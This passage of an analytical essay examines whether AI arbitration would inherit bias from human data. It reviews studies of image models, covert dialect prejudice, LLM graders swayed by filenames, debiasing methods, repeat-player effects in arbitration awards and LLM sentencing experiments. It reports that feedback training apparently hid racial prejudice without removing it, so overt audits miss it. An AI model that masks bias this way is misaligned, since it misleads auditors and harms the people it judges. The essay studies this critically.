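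Cooking was an extreme case. Amplification averaged 5 percentage points across the 212 activities studied, and slightly under half of them showed any. Zhao and colleagues then adjusted the model's answers jointly to try to keep the sex ratio for each activity within 5 points of the training data. This cut the average amplification by about 40 percent with almost no loss of accuracy, although men's share of the cooks rose only from 16 to 20 percent. Because the target was the training data's ratio, even complete success would have left the original imbalance in place.

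Companies often compress a finished model so that it costs less to run, and this can shift errors from one group to another even when the data stay the same. Hooker and colleagues removed 95 percent of the blond-hair program's weights, which are the numbers it had learned in training. Overall accuracy fell only from 94.7 to 93.4 percent, but the rate at which the program wrongly called men blond rose by about 50 percent, while the same rate for women rose by 6 percent.

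The researchers conclude that compression amplifies bias against under-represented groups, but their figures support this only in part. The 50 percent rise for men is an increase from about 0.9 to 1.4 percent, still well below the rate for women. The share of blond people the program missed also rose more for women, from 19 to about 27 percent, than for men, from 63 to about 68 percent. A later paper, *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), offers ways to identify the images most at risk, which developers can use to reduce the problem. Hooker also says that the length of training and some privacy techniques can affect accuracy for under-represented groups.

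These experiments all used image models, so the effect sizes may not carry over to a language model reading a building contract. But language models involve the same kinds of choices, and they also go through post-training, which can greatly change their biases.

### What post-training hides and what it may reverse

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence of how feedback on a model's answers affects racial bias. The researchers gave language models short texts in African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, and in standard American English. Many pairs differed only in dialect, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". The researchers then asked the models about each text's writer without mentioning race.

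The researchers tested twelve versions of five models, the newest of them GPT-4. Three of the older models linked the dialect most strongly with adjectives that included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Hofmann and colleagues compared the models' associations with surveys of American stereotypes going back to 1933. The associations were closest to those in the 1933 survey, but more negative than those in any of the surveys. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the pattern strongly enough for a general reaction to non-standard writing to fully explain it.

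The models answered very differently when the researchers asked openly about African Americans. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models trained with human feedback, the strongest open associations were all positive, although the strongest dialect associations were all negative. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that feedback training hid the prejudice without removing it.

They also ran mock trials, in which the models were more likely to convict hypothetical defendants who spoke African American English. In a murder case, the models chose the death penalty significantly more often when the defendant's statement was in the dialect. These tasks were artificial and much less detailed than the full criminal files on which researchers have since tested models, so the results show that dialect can change a decision but not how often it would do so in a real court.

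The models may also look worse than people partly because the surveys missed prejudice that people kept to themselves. People tell a survey only what they are willing to say, whereas the dialect test picks up associations that nobody has to state. Hofmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which listeners judged a Black speaker giving an alibi to be more criminal when he used the dialect. So the models' hidden prejudice quite plausibly comes from human writing, but their outward politeness seems to come largely from the developers. A tester who changed only a party's stated race could find nothing wrong with such a model, even if it marked down a homeowner for writing emails in the dialect.

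Hiring experiments from the following year found bias in the opposite direction. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models choose which job applicants to interview. With realistic details added, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent between groups. Where gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men in every model tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet.

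This seems to conflict with the claim that models reflect the data. Experiments with invented CVs have long found that human employers discriminate against applicants with Black-sounding names, and a model that copied those employers would do the same rather than favour them. Post-training may have overcorrected, which Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, consider plausible for similar results in another hiring study. Or the models may have picked up companies' public commitments to diversity, which people also wrote. Both explanations are compatible with premise 1 if "human-made data" is broad enough. But if a bias against Black people and a bias in favour of them both count as reflecting the data, we can predict very little from premise 1 about what a given model will do.

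The two findings are compatible. Karvonen and Marks studied reactions to identifiable groups, while Hofmann and colleagues studied dialect with no group named. Training a model to be careful about race and sex could produce both results. It might also leave other biases in place, which Howell and colleagues think has happened with prestige.

Howell and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, review the same scientific papers under different invented authors. In every field tested, papers attributed to Harvard or Stanford got higher quality scores than the same papers attributed to two little-known public universities. They note that developers have not targeted institutional status in post-training. Institutional status is probably a closer comparison for arbitration than race or sex, since a builder with dozens of past cases has a standing that a homeowner lacks.

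Developers' choices may also explain why one model shows a bias and another doesn't. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes a study in which Rickman changed only the gendered words in 617 real care records and had models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma described men's cognitive decline and fracture risk objectively but softened the same facts about women into emotional sensitivity and anxiety. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such gap. The two companies used different training data and methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause, but it does count against the idea that a model trained on human writing must have this bias.

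### Graders that react to a filename

The way people present a task can change a model's bias even after training. The most detailed recent evidence comes from models that grade texts or choose the better of two answers. Like arbitrators, these models must ignore irrelevant facts when judging something, although they do not decide legal cases. Researchers can also test them thousands of times.

Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked three models to give the writing in four documents a mark out of 10. Only the filename changed, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Chen" or "Document_from_Claude". Popov repeated each combination 152 times, which is enough to separate bias from noise. Compared with a human name or no name, a filename that credited an AI lowered the average marks from GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon and raised those from Claude Sonnet 5.5, in each case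 by only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

The effects on single documents were often much larger. Claude's average mark for one book extract varied by up to 0.85 points depending on the filename, or 44 percent of the gap between its highest- and lowest-rated documents. Gemini gave "Chen" 0.24 points more than "Sergey" for an exam answer and 0.35 points less for the book extract, but the difference averaged about 0.05 points across all four documents. An operator could therefore publish a test showing almost no average bias while individual parties still won or lost because of their names.

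In a small exploratory test with Claude and the exam answer, the effect of a filename label depended on how the model received the document. Putting "Claude" in the filename raised the average mark from 3.56 to 4.25 when Popov included the filename in the prompt, but lowered it from 4.77 to 4.49 when the model opened an uploaded file. The document and the model were the same in both cases, so an audit of a model may be a poor guide to a product that gives it documents in another way.

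Some biases fade as models improve. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) had models choose the better of two answers, then altered something irrelevant and measured how many choices changed. They counted only changes beyond those that occurred when they repeated the same prompt. Swapping the order of the answers changed 21 and 37 of every 100 choices by two older models, but at most 6 by the five models from 2026. The newer models reacted no less strongly than the older ones to an emotional tone or a citation. The citations were invented and some were implausible, so distrusting them may have been sensible.

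Lukassen and colleagues also tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. Two of these were adapted from the language model Qwen3.8-27B. When told that most people preferred the worse answer, Qwen changed 6 of every 100 choices, while the two adaptations changed 26 and 27. The researchers could not say which part of the conversion caused this, but the companies that adapted Qwen introduced the extra bias after it had learned from its original data.

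Most irrelevant details changed the decision models' choices in close cases. In most tests, 30 percent of choices made with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3 percent of those above 0.9. This experiment alone cannot show whether legal models behave similarly, but if they do, bias would do most of its damage in disputes where both sides have a reasonable case.

### How well corrections work

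Telling the model to be fair is the easiest correction, but it is not reliable. Earlier studies found that such instructions could remove demographic bias in simple tests, but Karvonen and Marks found that they failed once the hiring task included realistic details. Even though Lukassen and colleagues told every model to ignore the order of the answers, the order still affected all eight decision models.

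Changing the procedure works better where the bias has a simple structure. If the operator runs a decision model on the two answers in both orders and averages the probabilities, order can no longer favour either answer. An arbitration provider could do something similar by running each file twice, once with the claimant's case first and once with the respondent's. Other biases lack such a simple fix. Dialect bias, for example, can't be balanced this way because a homeowner's email can't be split evenly between two dialects.

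*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine correction methods on five somewhat older models, measuring how often each model agreed with human judgments of which answer was better. The largest gain, 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, came from combining a scoring guide, step-by-step reasoning and a second run with the answers swapped. The same method raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement by 7.5 points to 71 percent, the highest in the study. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed only small gains that could have been due to chance. The best correction therefore depends on the model, and an operator that changes models may have to find the best one again.

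Agreement with people is also an imperfect target, because people's choices are biased too. But Soumik found one bias where people were clearly the better guide. Four of the five models strongly favoured answers with headings and bullet points over plain prose with the same content. In a small check, those four chose the formatted version 73 to 97 percent of the time, while two human readers chose it 57 percent of the time.

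Researchers can also intervene inside a model by changing the long lists of numbers it uses to represent text. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, compared these numbers for ordinary answers and for the same answers with an irrelevant label or change of tone. The differences lay largely along a few consistent directions, which varied with the type of bias. Shifting the numbers along such a direction made the model give biased scores to ordinary answers, and shifting them the other way brought the scores of biased cases back towards normal. Random shifts of the same size had about a tenth of the effect.

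This shows that the directions are enough to produce or remove the bias, though Xu and colleagues don't claim that it normally arises only through them. The same measurements also helped predict which answers the model would mark down unfairly, including on three sets of questions kept out of training. An operator could use these predictions to send suspect cases to a person. The researchers examined the internals of three fairly small open models.

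Karvonen and Marks got the most encouraging result with a related method. They used a simple artificial dataset to find directions in the models' internal numbers linked to race and gender, then adjusted the numbers along those directions. This reduced every hiring gap to below 2.5 percent, and most to below 1 percent, with little loss of performance. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which an arbitration provider renting a commercial model would not normally have.

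### What is left of premise 1

Human-made data are clearly one cause of bias in these models, and for PULSE they were probably the main one. But Zhao and colleagues' model exaggerated the pattern in its data, the decision models acquired a bias that Qwen barely had, and feedback training seems to have hidden a prejudice without removing it. A defender could answer that these biases are human too, because people wrote the training objectives and scored the answers in post-training. That is true, but it changes who "ourselves" refers to in Broyde and Mei's question about rejecting a tool that merely reflects ourselves. Much of what the tool reflects is the decisions of one company, which could have decided differently and tested the result.

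The defence has a better case on correction, even though the causes of bias are hard to trace. Lukassen and colleagues could not explain the differences between models, partly because the companies keep their training data secret. But the corrections that worked best did not depend on knowing where the bias came from. Swapping the answers cancels an order bias whatever its origin, and Karvonen and Marks reduced the hiring gaps without establishing why they existed. A model is easier to correct than a person because testers can rerun the same case many times, and a successful correction applies to every later case.

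Bias in people can also be corrected without tracing its cause, by withholding information from them. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at an economics journal in which hiding authors' names reduced the acceptance rate for authors from top institutions. However, reviewers often recognise well-known authors anyway, and models can too. In Howell and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini identified who wrote six of the ten papers after the names were removed, and the researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts to stop it.

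Correcting a bias also depends on someone looking for it. *Bias in the Machine?* summarises Hooker's argument that fixing bias through the data requires knowing in advance which characteristics matter and having complete labels for them, which developers rarely do. Race and sex are obvious characteristics to test, but in the kitchen dispute someone would have had to think of testing whether the builder's past arbitrations made a difference.

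## Past arbitration awards as training data

A developer building a model to decide disputes will naturally turn to past decisions for training data, as the American Arbitration Association did when it trained its system on past awards. But companies that arbitrate often can influence who decides their cases, so past awards could favor those companies even if nearly every arbitrator is honest.

### How companies learn whom to pick

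The best-documented system handles disputes between investors and brokerage firms. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates the brokers, keeps a roster of more than 7,000 arbitrators. It draws names from the roster at random, typically ten for each seat on the panel. Under rules from 2007, each side can strike up to four names from a list and ranks the rest. FINRA adds the two rankings and appoints the arbitrator with the best total.

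FINRA pays arbitrators only for the cases they hear, so those on its roster who are never picked earn nothing. Arbitrators earn $300 for a hearing session of up to four hours, and between $1,200 and $2,900 for a typical case.

If both sides knew the arbitrators equally well, the investor would strike those who favour firms and the firm would strike those who favour investors, leaving someone from the middle. But most investors choose an arbitrator only once, while a brokerage firm does so repeatedly and can use its notes on how each arbitrator ruled in earlier cases. Firms reportedly keep private "strike lists" for this purpose.

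### What the securities awards show

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, studied 4,699 of these disputes from 1998 to 2019. They first measured how generous each arbitrator was by dividing the award in each case by the amount claimed, then using a regression to adjust for the allegations, the financial product, the size of the claim, the adviser's record, the place and the year. They classified arbitrators who gave less than others after these adjustments as industry-friendly.

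Adding the arbitrators' identities to the regression raised the share of variation in awards that it explained from 19 to 55 percent. Some of that increase was luck, because a regression with thousands of arbitrators will fit some of the variation by chance alone. When the researchers randomly shuffled the arbitrators among the cases, the regression still explained 37 percent. After they shrank their estimates to allow for this noise, the differences between arbitrators were still large. An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the amount claimed, or $33,600 on the median claim of $240,000.

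For 536 of the cases, the researchers also had the full random lists, so they could see who was available but not chosen. This is the strongest part of the study because everyone on a list was a candidate for the same case, so differences between cases can't explain who was picked. Arbitrators with below-average awards were about 50 percent more likely to be selected than those with above-average awards.

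Two other findings suggest that firms' advantage comes from knowledge. Consumers who hired lawyers specialising in securities arbitration got arbitrators whose awards were about 8 points higher than those of the arbitrators who heard self-represented consumers' cases. Firms' advantage also fell by more than half after 2007, when FINRA stopped letting parties strike as many arbitrators as they liked.

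If firms strike generous arbitrators, everyone on the roster has a reason to be a little less generous than the others. Comparing arbitrators with each other can't detect this second effect. Egan and colleagues modeled this competition, assuming that arbitrators care about both fairness and fees, and fitted the model to the data. They estimate that choosing arbitrators without any input from the parties would raise the average award by 8 percent of the amount claimed, or about $60,000. They attribute around 60 percent of that difference to firms' skill at striking names and 40 percent to the whole roster being less generous. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, so they deserve less confidence than the result from the random lists.

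In the model, arbitrators' own views of a fair award are unbiased on average, but they skew their decisions because of how they get work. An AI trained on such awards would partly reflect a payment scheme, which complicates Broyde and Mei's idea that a biased tool merely reflects ourselves.

### A thousand claims

An example shows what a model would learn from awards like these. Suppose 1,000 claims reach arbitration and half should succeed. Company-friendly arbitrators grant 40 percent of claims, and the others grant 60 percent. If each group decides 500 claims, claimants win 200 + 300 = 500, which is the correct total, although some individual cases may be decided wrongly.

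Now suppose the companies are better at choosing, and the friendly arbitrators decide 700 of the claims. Claimants then win

$$700 \times 0.4 + 300 \times 0.6 = 280 + 180 = 460$$

No arbitrator has changed their mind about anything, but 40 fewer claimants win. Selection has turned a disagreement among arbitrators into a bias.

The figure of 700 is higher than the securities data alone would support. If the two groups of arbitrators were equally common on the lists and the friendly group were 50 percent more likely to be picked, the friendly group would decide 600 claims and claimants would win 480. This calculation leaves out the competition effect, which would lower both groups' rates.

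A model fitted to the 1,000 awards, with no data on who decided each one, will predict a 46 percent success rate for claims like these. Its developer will probably test it on past awards left out of its training data. Claimants won 46 percent of those too, because the same companies helped choose the same arbitrators, so the test shows no error. Checking COMPAS scores against later arrests has the same weakness.

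A defender of AI arbitration could reply that claimants lose nothing, because they win 460 cases under the model, the same number as under the human arbitrators, and the model at least treats similar claims alike. A model also earns no fees, although a company might still shop around for one that suits it. The reply is fair if the test is whether the parties are worse off on average than before.

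But some claimants would be worse off. A claimant with a specialist lawyer could previously strike the arbitrators friendliest to companies, but would lose that option if a model decided. The bias would also affect disputes where neither side had an advantage in choosing arbitrators. A homeowner and a builder who were both new to arbitration might have drawn a balanced mix of arbitrators, giving the homeowner a 50 percent chance of winning. With the model, that chance would fall to 46 percent because of the arbitrators other companies had chosen in past cases.

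### Employment and consumer awards

Most research outside the securities industry relies on a California law that requires arbitration providers to publish basic facts about their consumer cases, including employment cases under agreements drafted by employers. *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (Colvin, 2011) used these disclosures to examine 1,213 awards made by American Arbitration Association arbitrators between 2003 and 2007. Employees won something in 31.6 percent of cases against employers who appeared once in the data and in 16.9 percent of cases against repeat players. Counting losses as zero, the average award was $40,546 against one-time employers and $16,134 against repeat players.

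Colvin then looked only at repeat employers and compared cases where the arbitrator had more than one case with the same employer to cases where the arbitrator had only one. Employees won 12.0 percent of the first group and 18.6 percent of the second. This gap is smaller but more worrying, because a large employer's good lawyers should help it in front of any arbitrator. The gap suggests either that arbitrators favour regular customers or that employers return to arbitrators they like.

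*After the Revolution* (Horton and Chandrasekher, 2015) at first found a similar pattern among 1,407 consumer awards from the same provider. Consumers won 42 percent of cases against one-time companies and 31 percent against repeat players. They won 23 percent of cases with repeat pairings, compared with 38 percent of other cases.

When the researchers then sorted companies by how often they arbitrated, the effect of repeat pairings disappeared. Companies with up to 127 cases did no better than one-time companies. The odds of a consumer win (wins divided by losses) were 79 percent lower against companies above that level and 94 percent lower against those with more than 276 cases. For a consumer who would otherwise have a 42 percent chance of winning, these figures imply a chance of roughly 13 percent and 4 percent, respectively.

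Horton and Chandrasekher argue that Colvin probably mistook the success of the companies that arbitrate most often for favouritism by arbitrators towards companies they had met before. Such companies meet the same arbitrator more than once simply because they have so many cases. In the consumer data, they accounted for 23 percent of awards but 64 percent of repeat pairings. The two researchers later found no pairing effect in employment cases either, as the legal blog Disputing reports in *Employment Arbitration After the Revolution*. But Colvin found one again in a later study with Mark Gough, so it remains unclear whether the effect exists.

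The top two tiers in the consumer study also contained only six companies, among them AT&T Mobility, Citibank and Sallie Mae. With so few, it is hard to know whether the result is due to frequent arbitration or to something particular to those six companies.

In the same data, consumers who hired the most experienced lawyers did far worse than consumers with no lawyer. The result was so odd that the researchers checked it, and they found that all 76 cases in this group came from a single law firm, which allegedly filed boilerplate complaints to harass lenders. A model trained on the awards could easily have learned that an experienced lawyer is a sign of a bad claim, without anyone necessarily checking why.

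### Innocent explanations

A low win rate doesn't show that arbitrators are biased. Parties tend to settle when they can both predict the result, which leaves arbitrators to decide the close cases. In theory, each side should win about half of those, whatever the law says. If claimants win far fewer, they may be pursuing weaker claims. Win rates also depend on the type of case. A comment on the blog Indisputably points out that some alarming figures, with businesses winning around 95 percent of the time, came almost entirely from debt collection, where businesses win even more often in court.

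So the useful comparison is between repeat players and other companies in arbitration, and repeat players might do better for several innocent reasons. Large companies can afford better lawyers. They learn how arbitration works, which matters more in a private system with few published decisions to study. They may also treat people more fairly, or have complaints procedures that resolve good claims before anyone files for arbitration.

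Early settlement is perhaps the most important of these explanations, because it could produce a large gap without any wrong decisions. Two companies might each face 100 claims, half of them good. The first settles nothing, so claimants win 50 of 100 awards. The second settles 40 of its 50 good claims. Arbitrators decide the remaining 60 and correctly grant 10, a win rate of 17 percent.

However, there is little evidence that settlement explains the advantage. *Arbitration Nation* (Chandrasekher and Horton, 2019) examined 40,775 cases from four providers. If settlement were the explanation, the companies that won most should also have ended more of their cases before an award. Most of the groups checked showed no significant difference. At the American Arbitration Association, the most frequent employers ended fewer cases early than one-time employers, by 10 percentage points, and still won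 more. At one smaller provider, ADR Services, frequent companies did end more cases early. These counts also don't show whether companies settled strong claims or weak ones, so the evidence weakens the settlement explanation without ruling it out.

Experience with arbitration seems to help claimants too. In most of the settings that Chandrasekher and Horton studied, people who hired a law firm that had handled several arbitrations won more often than people who represented themselves. These firms also settled more, and they probably turn away weak cases, which may explain some of their success.

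*Empirically Investigating the Source of the Repeat Player Effect in Consumer Arbitration* (2019), a preliminary paper by the same researchers, tries to determine whether companies do well in arbitration because they learn from it or because of characteristics they already had. Its abstract reports that 4,570 consumer awards fit the second explanation better. On this account, companies such as Citibank would do well in any forum. The securities study points the other way, but FINRA lets the parties strike and rank arbitrators, whereas in the consumer cases the American Arbitration Association usually appointed the arbitrator and the parties could only object. The advantage may well have different causes in the two systems.

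These explanations matter a great deal in judging whether arbitrators are honest, but they are a much weaker defence of a model trained on the awards. In the settlement example, every human decision was correct, but a model that can see the company's name would learn that claims against the second company succeed 17 percent of the time. That forecast is accurate, but it is an unfair starting point for judging one of the ten good claims, because the claimant's photographs and invoices would have to outweigh the weakness of other people's cases. The forecast would also become inaccurate if the company began settling fewer claims, which it might well do once a model that favoured it was deciding cases.

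### What the record leaves out

The largest gap is settled cases, which made up 59 percent of the 3,945 employment cases in Colvin's data. A settlement might be the best available evidence of what a strong claim is worth, since a company that expects to lose will usually pay, but it contains no decision for a model to learn from. Settlements are also hard to count, because the American Arbitration Association lists some of them as "withdrawn".

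Small disputes are also nearly absent from past awards. Only 184 of the 4,839 consumers in Horton and Chandrasekher's study asked for less than $1,000. In 2013, people filed 554,858 lawsuits for $25,000 or less in California alone, while the American Arbitration Association received 476 consumer claims of that size nationwide. A cheap AI arbitrator would be most attractive for these small disputes, but it could learn little about them from past awards.

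Most of the rest is confidential. California's law requires providers to name the company and the arbitrator and disclose the amounts claimed and awarded, but not to publish the decision. Colvin's data did not include even the legal basis of the claim. Outsiders can therefore use the public record to see who tends to win, but not to train a model to weigh evidence or to check whether arbitrators decided correctly. Only the provider has the full files, so the organisation selling the model may be the only one able to examine its training data.

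Some awards contain no reasons. American arbitrators don't have to give any unless the parties request them or the rules require them, and a short award may list only who pays how much. Suppose an arbitrator gives a homeowner $9,000 of a $20,000 claim. Perhaps half the roof was sound, or the homeowner's evidence was thin, or the arbitrator wanted to give both sides something. A model trained on the result would have no record of which reason applied, and one trained to write reasons might produce a respectable justification for a figure that was only a compromise.

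### Arbitrators' own errors of judgment

Even without any selection by companies, the awards would contain ordinary human mistakes. Helm, Wistrich and Rachlinski (2016), in *Are Arbitrators Human?*, ran experiments with elite commercial arbitrators. Indisputably's *Article Asks Whether Arbitrators are Human* reports that the arbitrators made three well-known errors and performed about as well as judges had in similar experiments.

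The arbitrators were susceptible to the conjunction fallacy, rating a detailed story as more probable than a part of it. A builder can't be more likely to have left out a seal and lied about it than to have left out a seal, but the fuller story often feels more convincing. The arbitrators were also susceptible to framing, answering differently depending on whether the same choice was described as a gain or a loss. Finally, they were susceptible to confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. This is a practical worry because many arbitrators admit to forming a view before the hearing.

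Guthrie, Franck and colleagues, in *Inside the Arbitrator's Mind*, got similar results from international arbitrators, who often decided by intuition. The arbitrators also generally did at least as well as judges, though the researchers warn that direct comparisons are difficult.

Unlike the award record, these experiments let researchers control what the arbitrators see and tell what caused a mistake. But the tasks are artificial. One test asked for the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The answer is five cents, but many people say ten. The writer at Indisputably, who is also an arbitrator, doubted that skill at such puzzles has much to do with judging whether a witness is telling the truth, and that seems reasonable.

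Most of these errors don't consistently help one side, but an exception arises when each party appoints its own arbitrator. *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration* describes survey experiments with arbitration professionals around the world, who tended to favour whichever party had appointed them. The researchers used experiments because parties do not choose their arbitrators at random, so past awards could not settle the question. Anyone who trains a model on those awards faces the same problem.

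None of these experiments compared arbitrators with a model, but the errors they found make human awards less suitable as training data. Defenders of the tool who stress how badly people decide also weaken the case for training a model on human decisions.

### Ways to repair the record

Developers have at least three options, and the cheapest is to reweight the awards. In the example of 1,000 claims, they could give less weight to awards by friendly arbitrators and more to the others, until the two groups had equal influence. The model would then learn (40 + 60) / 2 = 50 percent, which is correct.

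Reweighting would require knowing which arbitrators are friendly, and many have decided too few cases to tell. It also can't correct a tilt that the whole roster shares. If competition had pushed the two groups down to 36 and 56 percent, equal weights would give 46 percent, and nothing in the awards would show that the right answer was 50. Based on the estimates of Egan and colleagues, reweighting could correct at most about 5 of the 8 points that securities firms gain. It also can't supply the missing settled cases.

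Developers could instead pay experts to re-decide a sample of old cases and train the model on the corrected answers. This would help most if the experts could not see the companies' names or the original award, and if they earned a flat fee that no party controlled. Egan and colleagues suggest that weaker financial incentives, perhaps combined with a flat wage, would reduce arbitrators' pro-industry slant. Each case would need several experts working separately, because experts are prone to the errors that Helm and colleagues found. Their disagreements would also be informative, since a case that divides careful experts probably has no single right answer for a model to learn.

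Expert decisions are expensive, but developers could get much of the benefit by using them only for testing. Testing on a few hundred expert-decided files might reveal a bias that testing on tens of thousands of past awards would miss. Developers would need about 600 files to distinguish a 46 percent success rate from a 50 percent one by comparing the two rates, and probably fewer if they compared the model's decision with the experts' in each case.

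The remaining option is to use a model to study the awards while people continue to decide the cases. The model could estimate how each arbitrator tends to rule, much as the securities researchers did, and the provider could give the results to both sides before they strike any names. Consumers would gain the most, because companies already have some of this information. If both sides could spot a slanted arbitrator, competition for work would push arbitrators towards the middle. Earlier research found roughly this in disputes between unions and employers, where both sides know the arbitrators well.

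Rating arbitrators by their past awards seems the most promising use of the existing record, because it does not require those awards to be right. The ratings would still be relative. A homeowner could use them to see that one arbitrator awards less than another, but not whether both award too little.

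## Sixteen language models sentencing the same Chinese cases

Past awards show what a model might learn from human decisions, but not what models do when given a case file. The largest experiment on this comes from criminal law. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) had 16 language models sentence defendants in real Chinese cases, then altered legally irrelevant facts to see whether the sentences changed.

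The team's dataset, JudiFair, starts from 1,100 court judgments and 65 such facts, which the team calls labels. Of these, 25 concern the crime, the defendant or the victim, such as the defendant's savings or the season of the crime. The other 40 concern the proceedings, such as the judge's age, the defence lawyer's religion, or whether the court broadcast the trial online. Each label has at least two possible values, for a total of 161. Pairing every judgment with every value gives 177,100 versions.

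### One file, one changed fact

In one example, the defendant kidnapped someone and attacked them with a knife. To test the effect of the defendant's sex, the researchers write two otherwise identical versions of the file, one with the sentence "Defendant is male" and the other with "Defendant is female". They tell the model that it is a judge proficient in Chinese law, give it the legal limits (15 years for a single crime, 25 for several), and ask only for the crime, the verdict, the type of sentence and its length in months. They submit each version separately so the model can't compare them.

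Across all the files, Google's Gemini Flash 1.5 gave the woman a sentence about 11 percent longer than the man's on average, equivalent to 134 months for her and 120 for him.

The researchers dropped files where the changed fact was legally relevant. For example, an official's occupation matters in a bribery case, and Chinese law has special rules for defendants under 18 or over 75.

A weakness of the design is that the added sentence sometimes contradicts the rest of the file. If the file describes a city street and the added sentence puts the crime in the countryside, the model is told to treat the added sentence as true. This instruction resolves the contradiction but makes the fact more conspicuous than it would be in an ordinary judgment, which may exaggerate its effect.

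### Three measures

Inconsistency is the share of files in which the sentence changes at all when the fact changes. For label *l*, call this share p<sub>l</sub>. The overall figure is an average weighted by w<sub>l</sub>, the number of usable files for that label:

$$\text{Inconsistency} = \frac{\sum_l w_l\, p_l}{\sum_l w_l}$$

This measure includes noise, which occurs even at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's choice of words least random. Lukassen and colleagues subtracted the noise, but this formula leaves it in.

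Bias is a shift in one direction. The researchers measured it with a regression, which in simplified form is

$$\ln(\text{Sentence}_{iv} + 1) = \gamma + \alpha_v + \beta_i + \varepsilon_{iv}$$

Here *i* is the original file and *v* is the version, such as "female". The fixed effect β<sub>i</sub> accounts for everything about a file that stays the same, including how serious the crime was, so the regression in effect compares each file with itself. The average effect of the changed fact is α<sub>v</sub>, and ε is noise. The logarithm makes the comparison proportional, so a rise from 24 to 26 months counts about as much as one from 120 to 130. When Gemini Flash 1.5 sentenced female defendants, α was 0.108, and the 11 percent comes from e<sup>0.108</sup>, which is about 1.11.

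Imbalanced inaccuracy measures whether a model's sentences are further from the court's for one group than for another. Suppose the court gave 150 months, and the model gives men 100 and women 200. The model is biased, but it is wrong by 50 months for both sexes, so its inaccuracy is balanced. In practice the two measures overlap a good deal, because a model that is already too harsh makes a larger error whenever a bias lengthens the sentence.

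### Ruling out luck

A result is significant at the 10 percent level if chance alone would produce one at least that strong no more than 10 percent of the time. That is a reasonable standard for one test, but the researchers ran many. The 65 labels have 161 values in total, and one value of each label, such as "male", serves as the reference, which leaves 96 comparisons per model. Even a perfectly fair model would produce about ten significant results by chance.

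Hu and colleagues therefore calculated how likely a fair model would be to reach at least the number observed. With *N* comparisons, a threshold of τ and *k* significant results, the probability is

$$P = \sum_{l=k}^{N} \binom{N}{l}\, \tau^{l} (1-\tau)^{N-l}$$

Fourteen of the 15 models run at temperature 0 showed systematic bias on this test. The sixteenth model, DeepSeek V3, ran only at temperature 1. The 14 models' counts ranged from 19 to 39, and the probability of getting each count by chance rounds to zero. The formula treats the 96 tests as independent although they share the same files, so the exact probabilities should be read with some caution, but a typical count of 26 is far above ten.

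The exception was LFM 40B, which had 12 significant results, a number a fair model would reach about a quarter of the time. This is little evidence that it was fair, because it changed its sentence in 59 percent of files and missed the real sentence by 111 months on average. It may have been too erratic for a bias to show.

### How large the effects were

The team reports average inconsistency as "over 15%" and, in the next sentence, as around 18 percent of files. The figures in its appendix average 20.6 percent. The difference probably comes from two outliers, LFM 40B and a small version of DeepSeek R1, which both changed their sentences in more than half of the files. Excluding both lowers the average to 15.0 percent, and excluding only LFM 40B lowers it to 17.9 percent. The median is 17 percent, so changing one irrelevant fact altered a typical model's sentence in about one file in six.

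The models' sentences also differed from the real ones by an average of 65 months, or 219 percent. A sentence that is too short can be wrong by at most 100 percent, so the models must often have been far too harsh. This may be partly because they were instructed to assume that any mitigating factor missing from the file, such as surrender or remorse, did not exist.

Most of the significant biases were much smaller than this, between 1 and 10 percent of the sentence. On a five-year term, 10 percent is six months. A court would have good reason to reject these models for sentencing even without considering bias.

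The appendix lists the direction of the significant effects for most of the models. Some of the lists are incomplete, so these counts are minimums:

| Change to the file | Models giving longer sentences | Models giving shorter sentences |
|---|---|---|
| A higher court hears the case | 11 | 0 |
| Defendant detained or otherwise restricted before trial | 8 | 1 |
| Defendant has no savings, instead of a million yuan | 1 | 8 |
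| Defendant is female | 6 | 3 |
| Defendant belongs to an ethnic minority | 2 | 6 |
| Defendant's household registration is in another province | 2 | 2 |
| Judge has no savings, instead of a million yuan | 6 | 3 |

Court level is the clearest example of a model learning a real pattern and misapplying it. Higher courts generally hear more serious cases, so their recorded sentences tend to be longer. But the facts of the crime were identical in every version, so the name of the court added no information about what the defendant deserved.

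### Whether the models copied human judges

Hu and colleagues write that the biases "tend to mirror real-world judicial biases". Their main example is that women generally got lighter sentences in the nine models for which sex mattered. This would be good evidence for premise 1 of the training-data argument, but their tables show that women got heavier sentences in six of those nine models.

The six models that were harsher on women are the same six that were milder on ethnic minorities. That could be a real pattern, but someone may have swapped the reference groups for those models by mistake. If so, correcting the tables would make them match the text. Until the team clears this up, the claim about women is hard to rely on.

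Another example is household registration, the Chinese system that ties people to a home district. The team cites research finding that courts punish rural migrants more severely, and writes that the models do the same. But the experiment compared local defendants with those from another province, not rural with urban ones, and the models split evenly. The study the team cites for leniency towards women concerned jurors in a child sexual abuse case, not Chinese judges. A better check would be to estimate each effect in the real judgments and in the models' sentences for the same kinds of crime, then compare the two.

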